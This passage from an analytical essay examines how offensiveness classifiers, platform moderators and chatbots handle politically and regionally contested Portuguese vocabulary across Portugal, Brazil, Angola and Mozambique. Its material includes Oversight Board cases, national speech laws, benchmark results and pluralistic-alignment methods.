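If an auditor uses a program to guess which country each test post comes from, its mistakes can hide much of an offensiveness classifier's error on posts from Portugal. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 30% of posts from Portugal and 5% of posts from Brazil, and the test set has 100 posts from Portugal and 900 from Brazil. If the program assigns 15% of each country's posts to the other country, the posts it assigns to Portugal would include 85 from Portugal and 135 from Brazil. The measured error rate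 for Portugal would then be about 15% instead of 30%. The auditor should instead collect posts from people whose background is known and have annotators from the same country label them.

Small countries need larger samples than their share of users would give them. If a classifier makes no errors on ten posts from Mozambique, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%. If it makes 30 errors on 100 posts from Portugal, the true rate is probably between 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to show that something is wrong.

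A company also needs to repeat the audit when it relies on a model that someone else updates. In 2024, Ramos and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the same YouTube comments with the same settings, and it scored 55% on one day and 73% on another.

Outsiders can't do any of this for Meta because it doesn't publish the figures. In September 2024 the Oversight Board recommended that Meta publish the results of its internal audits of hate speech enforcement, covering both human reviewers and automated systems, in a form that people could compare "across languages and/or regions". Meta agreed to part of this. It would keep publishing how much hate speech it acted on, but share accuracy data only with the Board, in confidence.

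Meta later postponed even that, saying it wanted to finish moving to a system that relies on user reports first. In April 2026 the Board reported it was still waiting for the data. Meta's reason has some merit, since figures for the old system would soon be out of date. But unless Meta measures accuracy before the change, it can't show whether the change reduced mistakes, which was Meta's stated purpose.

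Because of the "and/or" in the recommendation, Meta could comply by publishing one accuracy figure for each language. The figure for Portuguese would be an average dominated by Brazil, like the 7.5% in the example. People in Portugal, Angola and Mozambique would need separate figures for Portuguese posts from each country.

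## Judging political speech under different histories and laws

Measuring separate error rates for Portugal, Angola and Mozambique requires test posts whose labels people in each country broadly agree on, and they agree least on posts about politics. Nearly everyone in Lisbon would call *merda* vulgar, whichever party they vote for. Their views on whether it is offensive to call Vasco da Gama's voyages *descobrimentos* ("discoveries") would depend on their politics, and perhaps on where their grandparents were born.

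Political offence also changes faster than vulgarity, because events change what people mean by a word. In Brazil, *golpista* can mean a con artist or someone who supports a coup. In 2016 the left used it for the politicians who removed President Dilma Rousseff. Since 2023 it has more often referred to supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, whom the Supreme Court convicted in 2025 of attempting a coup. The dictionary definition could have stayed the same throughout, but a classifier trained on posts from 2016 would associate the word with the wrong people.

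Governments also have an interest in how offensiveness is defined, especially for political speech. A ruling party has little reason to care whether *bunda* is rude, but it cares very much whether people may write that it stole an election. If a company asks officials what offends people in their country, the officials may list what they themselves find offensive.

### Four disputed histories

In 2018 more than a hundred historians and social scientists signed an open letter against the name of a planned "museum of the discoveries" in Lisbon. They objected that "discoveries" adopts the Portuguese point of view, since people already lived in Africa, Asia and America. Defenders consider it the established name for a period of navigation. The word also appears in the name of Lisbon's best-known monument to the voyages, the *Padrão dos Descobrimentos*. Brazilians have a similar dispute over the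 term *descobrimento do Brasil* for the Portuguese arrival in 1500, which many Indigenous activists call an invasion.

Portuguese soldiers called the colonial wars the *Guerra do Ultramar* (Overseas War) and the guerrillas they fought *turras*, short for *terroristas*. Those guerrillas later governed Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau, where they are national heroes. People in Portugal still disagree about the wars. In 2021 the Portuguese parliament mourned Marcelino da Mata, a Guinean-born commando who had fought for Portugal and won many decorations. The anti-racism activist Mamadou Ba called him a war criminal, and thousands of people signed a petition to expel Ba from the country. A moderator who wanted to remove whatever offended the Portuguese would have had to take a side, because the Portuguese disagreed among themselves.

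In Brazil, the dispute is over the military dictatorship of 1964 to 1985. Its defenders often call the coup a *revolução*, while the National Truth Commission identified 434 people whom the state killed or made disappear, most of them under the dictatorship. The 1968 decree AI-5 let the president close Congress and suspended habeas corpus for political crimes. Someone who posts a call for *um novo AI-5* is therefore asking for a return to the worst years of the regime, but a reviewer in Maputo might not recognize the reference.

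Angola's party labels come from its civil war, in which the MPLA, the governing party since independence in 1975, fought UNITA until 2002. *Kwacha*, a UNITA rallying cry that refers to daybreak, became a proud or hostile name for UNITA's people, depending on the speaker. It is also the name of the currency in Zambia and Malawi. The MPLA used the bland-sounding term *fraccionista* ("factionalist") for people it accused of joining an uprising in May 1977, and the purge that followed killed thousands. Because UNITA has drawn much of its support from the Ovimbundu, a party insult can also be an ethnic insult.

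A state's official view of political figures can change within months. Ver Angola, a news site, reported that Angola's parliament passed a law on honours for the fiftieth anniversary of independence by 104 votes to 71, with one abstention. The law provided decorations for the first two presidents, both from the MPLA, but not for Jonas Savimbi of UNITA or Holden Roberto of the FNLA, a third independence movement. UNITA voted against it. In October 2025 President João Lourenço announced that Savimbi and Roberto would also receive honours. A chatbot or moderator that treated the state's view of Savimbi as Angola's view would have needed updating after that announcement.

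In Mozambique, the result of the October 2024 election was itself in dispute. The electoral commission gave Daniel Chapo of Frelimo, the ruling party, 70.7% of the vote and Venâncio Mondlane 20.3%. Mondlane said he had won, and hundreds of people died in the protests and the police response. In December the Constitutional Council confirmed Chapo's victory but reduced his share to 65.2% and raised Mondlane's to 24.2%. A statement in November that Chapo had won less than 70% would have contradicted the official result at the time but matched the revised one a month later.

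Mondlane's supporters also used the slogan *anamalala*, roughly "it will end" in Makhuwa, the most widely spoken Bantu language in northern Mozambique. The slogan gave hope to people who wanted Frelimo out, but a Frelimo official might take it as a threat. A reviewer who knew only Portuguese would not recognise it.

### Party hatred in a Brazilian dataset

A dataset's definition of hate can reflect one country's political history. For HateBR, Vargas and colleagues collected comments on 30 posts from the accounts of three liberal and three conservative politicians in the second half of 2019, Bolsonaro's first year as president. Of those posts, 21 were about government. Three women with differing political views, who all had doctorates or were studying for them, then sorted the hateful comments into nine groups.

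| Kind of hate | Comments | Share of all hate labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partyism (hatred of a party's supporters) | 496 | 68.2% |
| Sexism | 97 | 13.3% |
| Religious intolerance | 47 | 6.5% |
| Apology for the dictatorship | 32 | 4.4% |
| Fatphobia | 27 | 3.7% |
| Homophobia | 17 | 2.3% |
| Racism | 8 | 1.1% |
| Antisemitism | 2 | 0.3% |
| Xenophobia | 1 | 0.1% |

The two political categories account for 528 of the 727 labels, or 73%, so a classifier trained on the combined "hate" label would learn mainly to detect hostility between Brazilian parties. Vargas and colleagues' best classifier had an F1 score of 78% for hate speech, but that score barely reflects how well it finds racism, because the tenth of the data set aside for testing would contain only about one racist comment.

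Party hatred can be dangerous enough to justify its own category. In July 2022 a Bolsonaro supporter shot dead Marcelo Arruda, a local official of the rival Workers' Party, at Arruda's own birthday party. The idea is not uniquely Brazilian, since the earlier dataset by Fortuna and colleagues had a category for ideology. But the words that count as hateful depend on the country. One of the published examples of hate speech calls a woman *vagabunda* ("bitch"), *comunista* and *mentirosa* ("liar"). In Portugal, where the Communist Party has seats in parliament, its members also use *comunista* to describe themselves. A model that had learned to treat the word as a sign of hate could remove a Portuguese candidate's campaign post.

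The category "apology for the dictatorship" is more specific to Brazil. Vargas and colleagues define hate speech as attacking or diminishing groups, or inciting violence or hate against them, and someone who praises a dead general may do none of these things. A defender of the category could reply that praising a regime that tortured its opponents threatens people who share those opponents' views today. This argument is convincing when a writer wants the torture to return, but less so when a pensioner says the streets were safer in 1970.

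Applying the category in other countries would require a list of dictatorships. António de Oliveira Salazar's rule in Portugal would clearly belong on it. Angola and Mozambique were one-party states until the early 1990s, and the same parties still govern them. A company would have to decide whether praising the one-party years was also hateful. A Brazilian team could include its own country's dictatorship without facing that question.

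### A Kenyan insult and a Colombian chant

Meta's rules on hate don't protect people on the basis of their political party, so they wouldn't cover most of the comments labelled as partyism in HateBR. In Kenya, however, politicians often seek votes through ethnic alliances, so an insult to a party's supporters can look like an insult to an ethnic group.

The case of *tugeges* began in February 2025, when Raila Odinga, a former prime minister from the Luo ethnic group, was running for African Union chairperson. A Facebook user posted that Rigathi Gachagua, a former deputy president and a Kikuyu, was supporting Odinga only to become popular among the Luo. Another user commented that Gachagua's statement was meant for *tugeges*, referring to his supporters. Meta's software removed the comment, and a moderator rejected the appeal.

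Both decisions were correct under Meta's slur list. Meta had added the word in January 2024, about 17 months after the election that made it popular. It comes from a Kikuyu term for someone so confused that they gape vacantly at the world. Experts told the Oversight Board that in 2022 people widely used it for Kikuyu voters they thought hadn't considered the consequences of their vote. People then began using it for uncritical voters of any ethnicity. The Board decided that the word wasn't a slur when the comment appeared, and arguably hadn't been one when Meta listed it.

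Kenya's official commission on ethnic relations was also undecided. In September 2023 it said it had no plans to ban the word. In June 2024 it warned people not to use it for those with a different political ideology, calling it hurtful and dehumanising, but left it out of its own list of hate speech. A public body like this can be useful to a platform, but people used the insult it warned against to criticise politicians' followers.

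Meta restored the comment on 23 July 2025, five months after it appeared. Meta had banned the word in its "Swahili markets", although the word is Kikuyu and its political meaning is Kenyan. If those markets included other countries, people there were under the same ban because of an election they hadn't voted in. The same mistake could happen with *kwacha* in a list for "African Portuguese".

In the Colombian case, the word was more clearly a slur. In May 2021 a regional news outlet shared a 22-second video of people protesting against a tax reform. The protesters sang that President Iván Duque was an *hijo de puta* and told him *deja de hacerte el marica en la tv*. Facebook (now Meta) translated the second phrase as "stop being the fag on tv". About 19,000 people viewed the post and fewer than five reported it. One reviewer removed the post for *marica*, and another upheld the removal.

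The translation may have made the chant sound more like a remark about Duque's sexuality than it was. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombia protests*, *marica* can also mean "idiot" in Colombia, so the line could be a demand that the president stop acting like an idiot. But the Board pointed out that using a word for gay men to mean "idiot" still associates them with something bad, even when the singers aren't thinking of them.

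The Board agreed that none of Facebook's exceptions for slurs covered the chant, but ordered the company to restore the video under its newsworthiness allowance, which lets Facebook keep content that breaks a rule if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. The video showed a protest at an important moment in Colombian politics, the slur occurred once, and the crowd was criticizing the government.

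This was a good result for one video, but it would be hard to repeat. Reviewers couldn't apply the allowance themselves. They had to refer the post to Facebook's policy team, and the company didn't publish the criteria for doing so. Nobody referred this one. To get the allowance, the other protesters who posted the same chant would have needed a reviewer who understood Colombian politics and had time to refer their posts.

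### The call to besiege Brasília

Knowing the politics was a reason to leave up posts containing *marica* and *tugeges*, but a reason to take down a post in Brazil. On 3 January 2023, two days after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president, a Facebook user posted a video in which a general who supported Bolsonaro told people to "hit the streets" and go to Congress and the Supreme Court. An image of fire in the square where both buildings stand carried the words "Come to Brasília! Let's Storm it!" and a call to besiege the three powers (the presidency, Congress and the court).

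Four users reported the video seven times in two days. According to the Oversight Board's *Brazilian general's speech* (2023), seven reviewers looked at it and all left it up. They worked in Europe, and Meta said they were fluent in Portuguese and knew enough about Brazilian culture. On 8 January, Bolsonaro's supporters broke into all three buildings. Meta removed the video on 20 January, after the Board picked the case.

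The Meta rule these reviewers should have applied bans calls to force entry into a "high-risk location", such as a parliament, only if the surrounding area is also a "temporary high-risk location". Meta gave all of Brazil that status from 1 September 2022 to 22 February 2023 because of unrest around the election. The same video might not have broken this rule in a quiet year.

The evidence that the reviewers' location caused the mistake is weak. "Let's storm it" is clear in any variety of Portuguese. Meta suggested that missing punctuation might have made the call look like a comment on events, that the reviewers might have missed the violation in the video, or that several updates to the rules might have confused them. The Oversight Board thought the first and third explanations meant that the reviewers hadn't watched the video carefully. Meta doesn't ask reviewers to record their reasons,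 so nobody can tell which explanation is right.

Local knowledge would have mattered more for other posts that week. The video also included the line "we demand the source code", a slogan in Brazil of people who claimed that the voting machines were rigged. To an outsider, it sounds like a complaint by programmers. Organisers invited people to *a festa da Selma* ("Selma's party"), a code name for the gathering in Brasília. A reviewer from Portugal could understand every word of that invitation and see nothing wrong with it.

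Meta was also watching less closely than before. It had run a special operations centre for the election at various times between September and November, but had none active on 3 January. The Board noted that disputing an election is normally protected speech, but that this post was not protected because it called for an invasion while supporters were asking the army to step in. Reviewers therefore had to know what was happening that week, which demands more than knowing Brazilian Portuguese.

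Meta made the opposite mistake with the Arabic word *shaheed*, roughly "martyr", which many Muslims use for victims of violence, including their own relatives. Meta removed posts that used the word for anyone on its list of terrorists, including news reports. The Oversight Board's *Meta Must Loosen Restriction on Online Speech in Arabic-speaking and Muslim Communities* called it Meta's most censored word. The Board proposed removing these posts only if they also contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of weapons, a call to use them or a reference to an attack Meta has listed. Meta agreed to end the blanket ban in 2024.

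### What the four countries' laws cover

A platform that doesn't trust its own judgment about politics might prefer to follow national law. The four countries are fairly close on race, but they differ more on homophobic speech and most on politics.

| Country | Racist speech | Homophobic speech | Political speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | Law 7,716 of 1989: two to five years in prison for inciting discrimination on social media | the same law, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2019 | inciting the armed forces against the constitutional powers is a crime; criticising those powers is expressly lawful |
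| Portugal | Article 240 of the Penal Code: six months to five years for publicly inciting hatred | the same article, since 2007 | Article 240 doesn't cover political beliefs; insulting the president is a crime |
| Angola | Penal Code of 2020: inciting discrimination is a crime, and a racist motive raises the penalty for threats by half | the same provisions | a political motive also raises the penalty for threats; insulting the president is a crime |
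| Mozambique | the constitution requires the law to punish acts that create division or discrimination by race or ethnic origin | the constitution doesn't name sexual orientation | the constitution includes political choice among the grounds |

Portugal expanded its criminal law on discrimination in stages. Pereira, in *O crime de discriminação*, explains that the 2007 reform added sex and sexual orientation as protected characteristics and extended the law to threats and material spread by computer. Later amendments added gender identity and disability. Alves (2024) surveyed the law and still found it insufficient.

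Angola used to apply Portuguese law, but in the preamble to the *Lei que aprova o Código Penal Angolano* (2020), its Assembleia Nacional calls it imperative to replace the Portuguese Penal Code of 1886. The new code gives political convictions more protection than Portugal's does. According to the news article *Angola* (2020), it lists political or ideological convictions beside race and sexual orientation among the motives that raise the penalty for a threat. Someone who threatens a neighbour for supporting UNITA therefore faces the same increase in penalty as someone who threatens him for being gay. The provision is closer to HateBR's partyism than to Portuguese law, though it covers only threats.

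Similar laws can also work very differently in practice. Insulting the president is a crime in both Portugal and Angola. In 2023 an Angolan court gave the influencer Ana da Silva Miguel, known as Neth Nahara, six months in prison for insulting President Lourenço in a TikTok video, and a higher court raised the sentence to two years. Mozambican prosecutors charged the economist Carlos Nuno Castel-Branco with a crime against state security over a Facebook post criticising the president, but a court acquitted him in 2015. A platform that compared only the texts of such laws would miss how much the outcome depends on the courts.

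The rules on platforms' own liability have also diverged. Until June 2025, Brazilian law generally made a platform liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. The Supreme Court then ruled that this gave people too little protection. A platform can now be liable if it ignores a private complaint about illegal content. Even without a complaint, it must act against the mass spread of certain serious material, including calls for a coup and racist or homophobic incitement, and it is liable if its system for doing so fails. The judges kept the court-order rule for defamation and insults, so a politician can't make a platform liable by complaining about an unflattering post.

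The European Union's Digital Services Act applies in Portugal. Under the Act, a platform isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it does, and no government may require it to monitor everything. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. The Act mostly leaves other European and national laws to define what is illegal. In Brazil, a coup video like the one from Brasília would therefore create a duty to look for similar posts, whereas in Portugal the duty would usually begin with a notice or a risk assessment.

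### Telling a law from a demand for silence

Angola's new rules look similar to these at first. Law 6/26, on false information on the internet, took effect on 4 August 2026 and covers platforms based abroad if they aim content at Angolans. According to Afriwise's *Law Against False Information on the Internet*, a law firm's summary, platforms must remove false content, label sponsored posts and report monthly to the communications regulator about fake accounts and disinformation. The law also protects satire.

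*Angola’s “fake news” law reveals a fear of the truth*, an article on Maka Angola, a site critical of the government, reports that the law's drafters copied passages from a Brazilian bill that Brazil's Congress still hasn't passed. Where the Brazilian bill refers to the number of removals that platforms "reversed", the Angolan law has *revestidas*, roughly "clothed". The shared language made the text easy to copy, but Angola didn't import the institutions that would have applied it in Brazil.

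Maka Angola mainly objects to who decides what is false. An administrative body can rule content false without a judge, platforms must remove it immediately, and the writer can appeal only afterwards. The president appoints the regulator's board. If UNITA disputed the result of the 2027 election, as it did in 2022, an agency under the winner's supervision could order its posts removed during the weeks when they mattered most. This is dangerous even if the agency is honest, because an official figure can be wrong for two months, as the Mozambican count was.

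Reports of the penalties conflict. The state news agency, in allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026), reports prison terms of up to ten years. Maka Angola reports that the final law drops separate prison terms and instead raises the penalties for existing crimes by up to half. Maka Angola is probably right, because it refers to the numbered articles, while the agency may have used an earlier draft. They agree on the maximum fine for an organisation, which the agency gives as 400 minimum wages and Maka Angola as 40 million kwanzas, about 44,000 US dollars at the late 2025 exchange rate. Meta could easily pay that, but the law also allows the closure of a platform that repeats a very serious offence.

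The law does address a real problem. In June 2026 VIGINUM, a French agency that investigates foreign online interference, identified 48 Facebook accounts that showed signs of being fake and promoted the Angolan government and the MPLA. It couldn't establish who was behind them. Maka Angola suggests judging the regulator by whether it investigates networks like this one or starts with the government's critics. This is a good test, and a platform can apply it by counting how many removal orders concern each side's posts.

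The law's origins are a reason for caution. RTP África reported that the draft would apply inside and outside Angola to false communications considered harmful to the state. In an October 2025 letter published by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2025), press-freedom groups asked the minister to amend the draft. The year the law took effect, parliament also passed a bill on nongovernmental organisations and a cybersecurity law. Human Rights Watch's *Angola* (2026) describes the bill as vague and excessive, and allAfrica's *Angola* (2026) reports that UNITA opposed the cybersecurity law. EU SEE, which monitors conditions for civil society, reports that the transitional council acting as Guinea-Bissau's parliament has also approved a law on false information online.

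Whether a country is a democracy doesn't settle whether a particular order is legitimate. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X for more than a month in 2024, after the company refused to suspend accounts and had no legal representative in the country. Critics objected that many of the orders were secret and that one judge, Alexandre de Moraes, both oversaw the investigations and issued the orders. The court's supporters pointed to the attack on Brasília. Both sides had a point. Account holders who can't read the orders against them face the same difficulty in Brazil as in Angola.

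A platform should therefore consider the removal order itself as well as the country that issued it. It should ask whether the decision came from a court independent of the person criticised, whether the order identifies a specific post and a specific harm, and whether the writer can contest it in time. The human rights test in Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires much of this. An order to remove the call to storm Congress could pass, but an order from a regulator whose board the president appoints to remove a claim that he is corrupt would fail.

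### Local rules or one rule for everyone

The table shows the results of applying the two simplest policies to five posts. "Local" means following the law and prevailing norms of the country concerned, and "global" means applying one written rule everywhere without local exceptions.

| Post | Local | Global |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The call to storm Brasília | removed | removed only if reviewers know about the unrest |
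| The Colombian chant with *marica* | probably stays | removed as a slur |
| The Kenyan comment with *tugeges* | stays | removed if the word is on the list |
| An Angolan's insult to the president | removed | stays |
| A Portuguese post praising the "discoveries" | stays, though a reader in Luanda may object | stays |

The local policy works well for the first three posts, because people in each country understand the words and the situation. It fails the Angolan, who loses the protection he needs most against his own government. It also fails minorities when a company treats the majority's habits as the local norm. Even if most Colombians don't mind *marica*, a gay Colombian can't be sure that nobody means it as an insult to him.

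The policy is unclear about posts that cross borders. If an Angolan living in Lisbon writes that the MPLA stole an election, Portuguese law protects the post, while Angola's law may treat it as false information aimed at Angolans. Removing it everywhere would let the Angolan regulator control what people read in Portugal.

The global policy protects the Angolan critic. But reviewers can't learn from one written rule that "Selma's party" is a riot, or that *tugeges* has lost part of its ethnic meaning. Unless someone supplies that knowledge, they will use the politics they know. Applying the same rule everywhere wouldn't make it neutral either. A worldwide ban on praising dictatorships, for example, would depend on which governments the company's staff had learned to call dictatorships.

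As with slurs, a company could keep the same rules everywhere and ask people from each country what a phrase means. For political speech, those people would also have to judge how dangerous the phrase is that week. The company would treat national law separately from its own rules. If a valid order from one country required it to remove a post that its rules allowed, it could hide the post only in that country, tell the writer and publish the order.

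Even this would be a serious loss for the exile in Lisbon. If the company hid the post only in Angola, the people who had voted in the stolen election couldn't read about it there, though everyone else could. Refusing would be right if the order were simply an attempt to protect the MPLA, but the government could then close the platform, and Angolans would lose everything else on it. The company would have to decide case by case, preferably with advice from Angolans outside the government.

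Those advisers need to differ in politics as well as region. Ten people from Luanda might be enough to start with for *cabra*, but if all ten were MPLA members, they could agree completely on *kwacha* or *fraccionista* and still give the company only the party's view. Recording advisers' politics can endanger them in a country where critics go to prison, so the company should keep that information from anyone who could hand it to the state.

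## Setting how a chatbot answers speakers from different countries

Even a platform that understands *kwacha* has few options for a post containing it, such as removing the post, hiding it in one country or attaching a note. A chatbot has more options because it writes the text itself, usually for one person. If a user asks what the word means, the chatbot can explain the political sense or ask whether the user means the currency.

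A chatbot can also help before anyone takes offence, whereas a platform usually gets involved only after people have read the comment. If the woman in Porto asks a chatbot for a comment to put under the photograph of her cousin's daughter in Recife, it can suggest *que menina linda!* and explain how *rapariga* might sound to the girl's schoolfriends.

In other ways a chatbot's job is harder than a moderator's. It has to choose a word for a girl or a Black person whenever a story or translation needs one, while a moderator can leave a post alone. Its mistakes are also harder to notice. If it refuses to write the parent in Coimbra a story about *uma rapariga de oito anos*, the parent will probably reword the request or give up, and nobody else will see the refusal.

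Asking the user to clarify is useful only if the answer would change the reply. The parent has already used *rapariga* in its harmless sense, so the chatbot can use it too. Copying the user's words works well for everyday vocabulary but badly for names for groups of people. A user who writes *paneleiro* about a neighbour hasn't shown that the neighbour accepts the word.

### Brazilian by default, European on request

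When a user's words give no clue to their country, most models answer in Brazilian Portuguese. Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026) measured this in *P3B3* with 74 conversations, containing 203 user messages, that two language experts wrote to avoid signs of either Brazilian or European Portuguese. In one, a user whose car is at the garage asks what other transport they could use. A Brazilian reply would mention the *ônibus* (bus), and a European one the *autocarro*.

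The team ran 20 models under three conditions: with no instruction about variety, with a request for Brazilian Portuguese, and with a request for European Portuguese. Google's Gemini-3-Flash then scored the replies on a scale that, after conversion, runs from 0 (fully Brazilian) to 100 (fully European). The table shows results for seven of the models.

| Model | No instruction | Asked for Brazilian | Asked for European |
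| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabiá-4 (specialised for Brazil) | 8.1 | 4.6 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.6 | 10.6 | 47.7 |
| Gervásio-70B (adapted for Portugal) | 22.8 | 10.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.5 | 11.9 | 93.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |
| AMALIA-9B (built for Portugal) | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |

With no instruction, 18 of the 20 models scored below 50 and 14 scored below 25. The larger, more recent models scored closer to 50, but that isn't necessarily good, because a model could get such a score by writing half its replies in each variety or by mixing *autocarro* with Brazilian grammar in the same sentence. The experts found many such mixtures in the weaker models' replies.

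Gemini scored its own replies as well as its competitors', and the project that built AMALIA paid for the research. Neither seems to have distorted the main results. Two separate classifiers, one of them the identifier by Sousa and colleagues, also rated AMALIA the most European model without instructions and Gemini the most European when the models were asked for European Portuguese. On a sample of 200 replies, Gemini's scores agreed with those of two linguists (0.81) better than the linguists agreed with each other (0.69).

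The best models can write almost perfect European Portuguese, so if a company's chatbot answers users in Porto in Brazilian Portuguese, the company has usually just not told it to use the European variety. One instruction at the start may not be enough for weaker models, because those that began with a modest score for European Portuguese drifted back towards Brazilian as the conversation went on. Machine translation also tends towards Brazilian Portuguese, but Costa and Padó (2026), in *A Comparison of Methods to Bias Translation Toward Portuguese Variants*, found that all four methods they tried could shift it towards European Portuguese to some extent.

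Portugal's models only partly solve the problem. Gervásio's developers made it by training a Llama model further on European Portuguese, and its smaller version scored 12.7 without instructions, about the same as the Llama model of that size. AMALIA's initial training also included European Portuguese, and it does default to that variety. But it still wrote a lot of European Portuguese when asked for Brazilian, which would irritate a Brazilian student using it in Lisbon.

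### Local grammar, imported norms

The P3B3 conversations cover topics such as transport, shopping and household products, and the score measures only which variety of Portuguese a reply uses. A model could score 100 and still refuse the bedtime story, or write flawless Brazilian Portuguese and call a user's daughter a *rapariga*. The scale has no proper place for an Angolan reply, though Ferreira and colleagues suggest extending the test to Angola, Mozambique and Cape Verde.

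The same limit applies to national models. AMALIA's fluency doesn't show whose judgments determine what it refuses to say. A school in Portugal that wanted to use it would need to know who rated its answers during training, and could test it on a few dozen sentences containing *rapariga*, *cabra* and *preto*.

*CultureLLM*, an older project by Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), shows how a language can stand in for a country without speakers elsewhere noticing. The researchers adapted GPT-3.5 to nine "cultures", defined by language. They took 50 questions from the World Values Survey, such as whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life, generated reworded versions, and trained a model on each culture's typical answers. They then tested whether the models could recognise offensive or abusive text.

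CultureLLM gives the territory for Portuguese as "Brazil and parts of Latin America". All five Portuguese test sets came from Brazil, with 5,250 texts from OffComBR, HateBR and ToLD-Br. CultureLLM-Pt was therefore at best a Brazilian model, and its scores could not have revealed a problem in Portugal or Angola. None of the 50 survey questions asks which words offend people.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that language is only part of culture, but argue that they had to divide cultures by language because most available tests are sorted that way. That was a reasonable excuse for a research project. A company that sold the result as a model for Portuguese speakers would be choosing Brazil's norms for all of them.

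### One question from three cities

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people with differing values, rather than a single average of those values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms, which lead to quite different chatbots.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question in a single reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a substantial part of the population agrees with it. Developers can add other limits, such as safety.

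A steerable model answers a question in a way that faithfully reflects a given attribute, such as a country, a philosophy or a set of values. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a given population would. If 30% of that population answer "yes", the model answers "yes" 30% of the time.

Suppose three people, one each in Lisbon, São Paulo and Maputo, type *preto é ofensivo?* ("is *preto* offensive?") to a chatbot, asking about *preto* as a word for a Black person. The table again assumes that many people in Lisbon find it insulting. The percentages behind the last row are invented.

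| Form | Lisbon | São Paulo | Maputo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range of reasonable answers | the views found in all three places | the same reply | the same reply |
| Steered to the user's city | it insults many people, so choose another word | it depends on who says it and how | no evidence to steer by |
| Matched to the population | "yes" for 60% of users, "no" for 40% | "yes" for 30%, "no" for 70% | no survey to match |

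The matched model is plainly wrong for this job, because two friends in Lisbon could ask the same question and get opposite answers, and neither would learn that people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this kind of model mainly for simulating populations, for example to test a survey before paying to run it. They also point out that somebody has to choose the population. If it were all native speakers of Portuguese, Brazilians would dominate again.

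One study suggests that ordinary training makes models less like any population. It compared several models' answers to opinion surveys with those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. For Google's Gemma, the distance from American answers rose from 0.36 before the final training to 0.52 after it. These models are old, and the comparison included no Portuguese-speaking country. But if newer models behave similarly, a chatbot could give every user the same verdict on *preto* even where opinion is split 60 to 40.

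Giving the whole range of views shows disagreement, but it requires a long reply. It doesn't work in a story, where the chatbot must choose one word for a character. Someone must also decide which views are reasonable. Many white people in Lisbon may see nothing wrong with *preto*, and by the definition a view that common belongs in the answer. A reply that included both this view and that of Black residents without saying who held each would create a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models were bad at this.

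Earlier systems produced a range of views by having one model merge the answers of several others, each trained on a different community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to produce the range itself. This would take less computing power to run, but the model still couldn't give a Mozambican view that nobody had collected.

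Steering is the most practical approach, and most attempts to adapt chatbots to a culture use it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as steering because it adapts a model to one user's values. Steering can lead to stereotyping. A chatbot that knows only that a user is in Lisbon may treat her as a typical white Portuguese person when she is Brazilian or Black.

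Much of that danger disappears if the chatbot bases its answer on where the user will use the word instead of who the user is. The Brazilian student needs to know how *preto* sounds in Lisbon if she is about to describe her lecturer to her classmates, and how it sounds at home if she is writing to her grandmother. When the answer depends on the place and the request leaves it unclear, the chatbot should ask.

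### Choosing the jury

Even a reply about Lisbon depends on whose opinion in Lisbon counts. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that makes this choice explicit. It learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new text. The developer decides who sits on a jury, for example six women and six men with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit those seats, predicts their votes, and combines the juries' results.

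Jury learning can change the jury to suit the text, so a developer could choose Black jurors for text containing *preto* and lesbian jurors for text containing *sapatão*. It can also predict which jurors would disagree and find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for classifying toxic comments. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as juries drawn from the dataset by default, and they changed 14% of the classifications. Predictions for individual jurors were wrong by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model that predicts one answer for everybody. The moderators weren't a sample of the public, so another group's juries might have changed far more or far fewer classifications.

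A chatbot developer could use the same method on draft replies, by training the model to prefer those that a suitable jury would accept. Sorensen and colleagues describe a formula for combining the jurors' scores, where j is a juror's score for the reply, n is the number of jurors and α sets how much weight the least satisfied people get:

w = ((1/n) × sum of j^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α))

When α is 0, the formula above gives the ordinary average. When α is 1, the formula doesn't work, and the geometric mean replaces it. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest score on the jury. In this invented example, one juror from each city scores two versions of a story out of ten.

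| Draft | Lisbon | São Paulo | Maputo | α = 0 | α = 1 | Very large α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls the hero *preto* | 1 | 9 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Calls the hero *negro* | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5 |

Averaging selects *preto*, even though the juror in Lisbon hates it. The other two settings select *negro*, which all the jurors can tolerate, though none likes it much. A very large α in effect lets any one country veto a word, so it has the same drawback as that rule, and the result depends on the strictest juror. A low score from Lisbon might also just reflect stricter scoring there.

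The method can represent only people whose judgments somebody has collected. ToLD-Br had five Black annotators, each of whom would have labeled about 1,500 tweets if the work was shared equally. A jury of Black Brazilians based on that dataset would consist of predictions about five volunteers at one university. No large dataset includes Mozambican annotators. Software could easily predict how a Mozambican juror might vote by extrapolating from Brazilians, but the prediction would not be based on any Mozambican's judgments.

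### What Brazilians made of it

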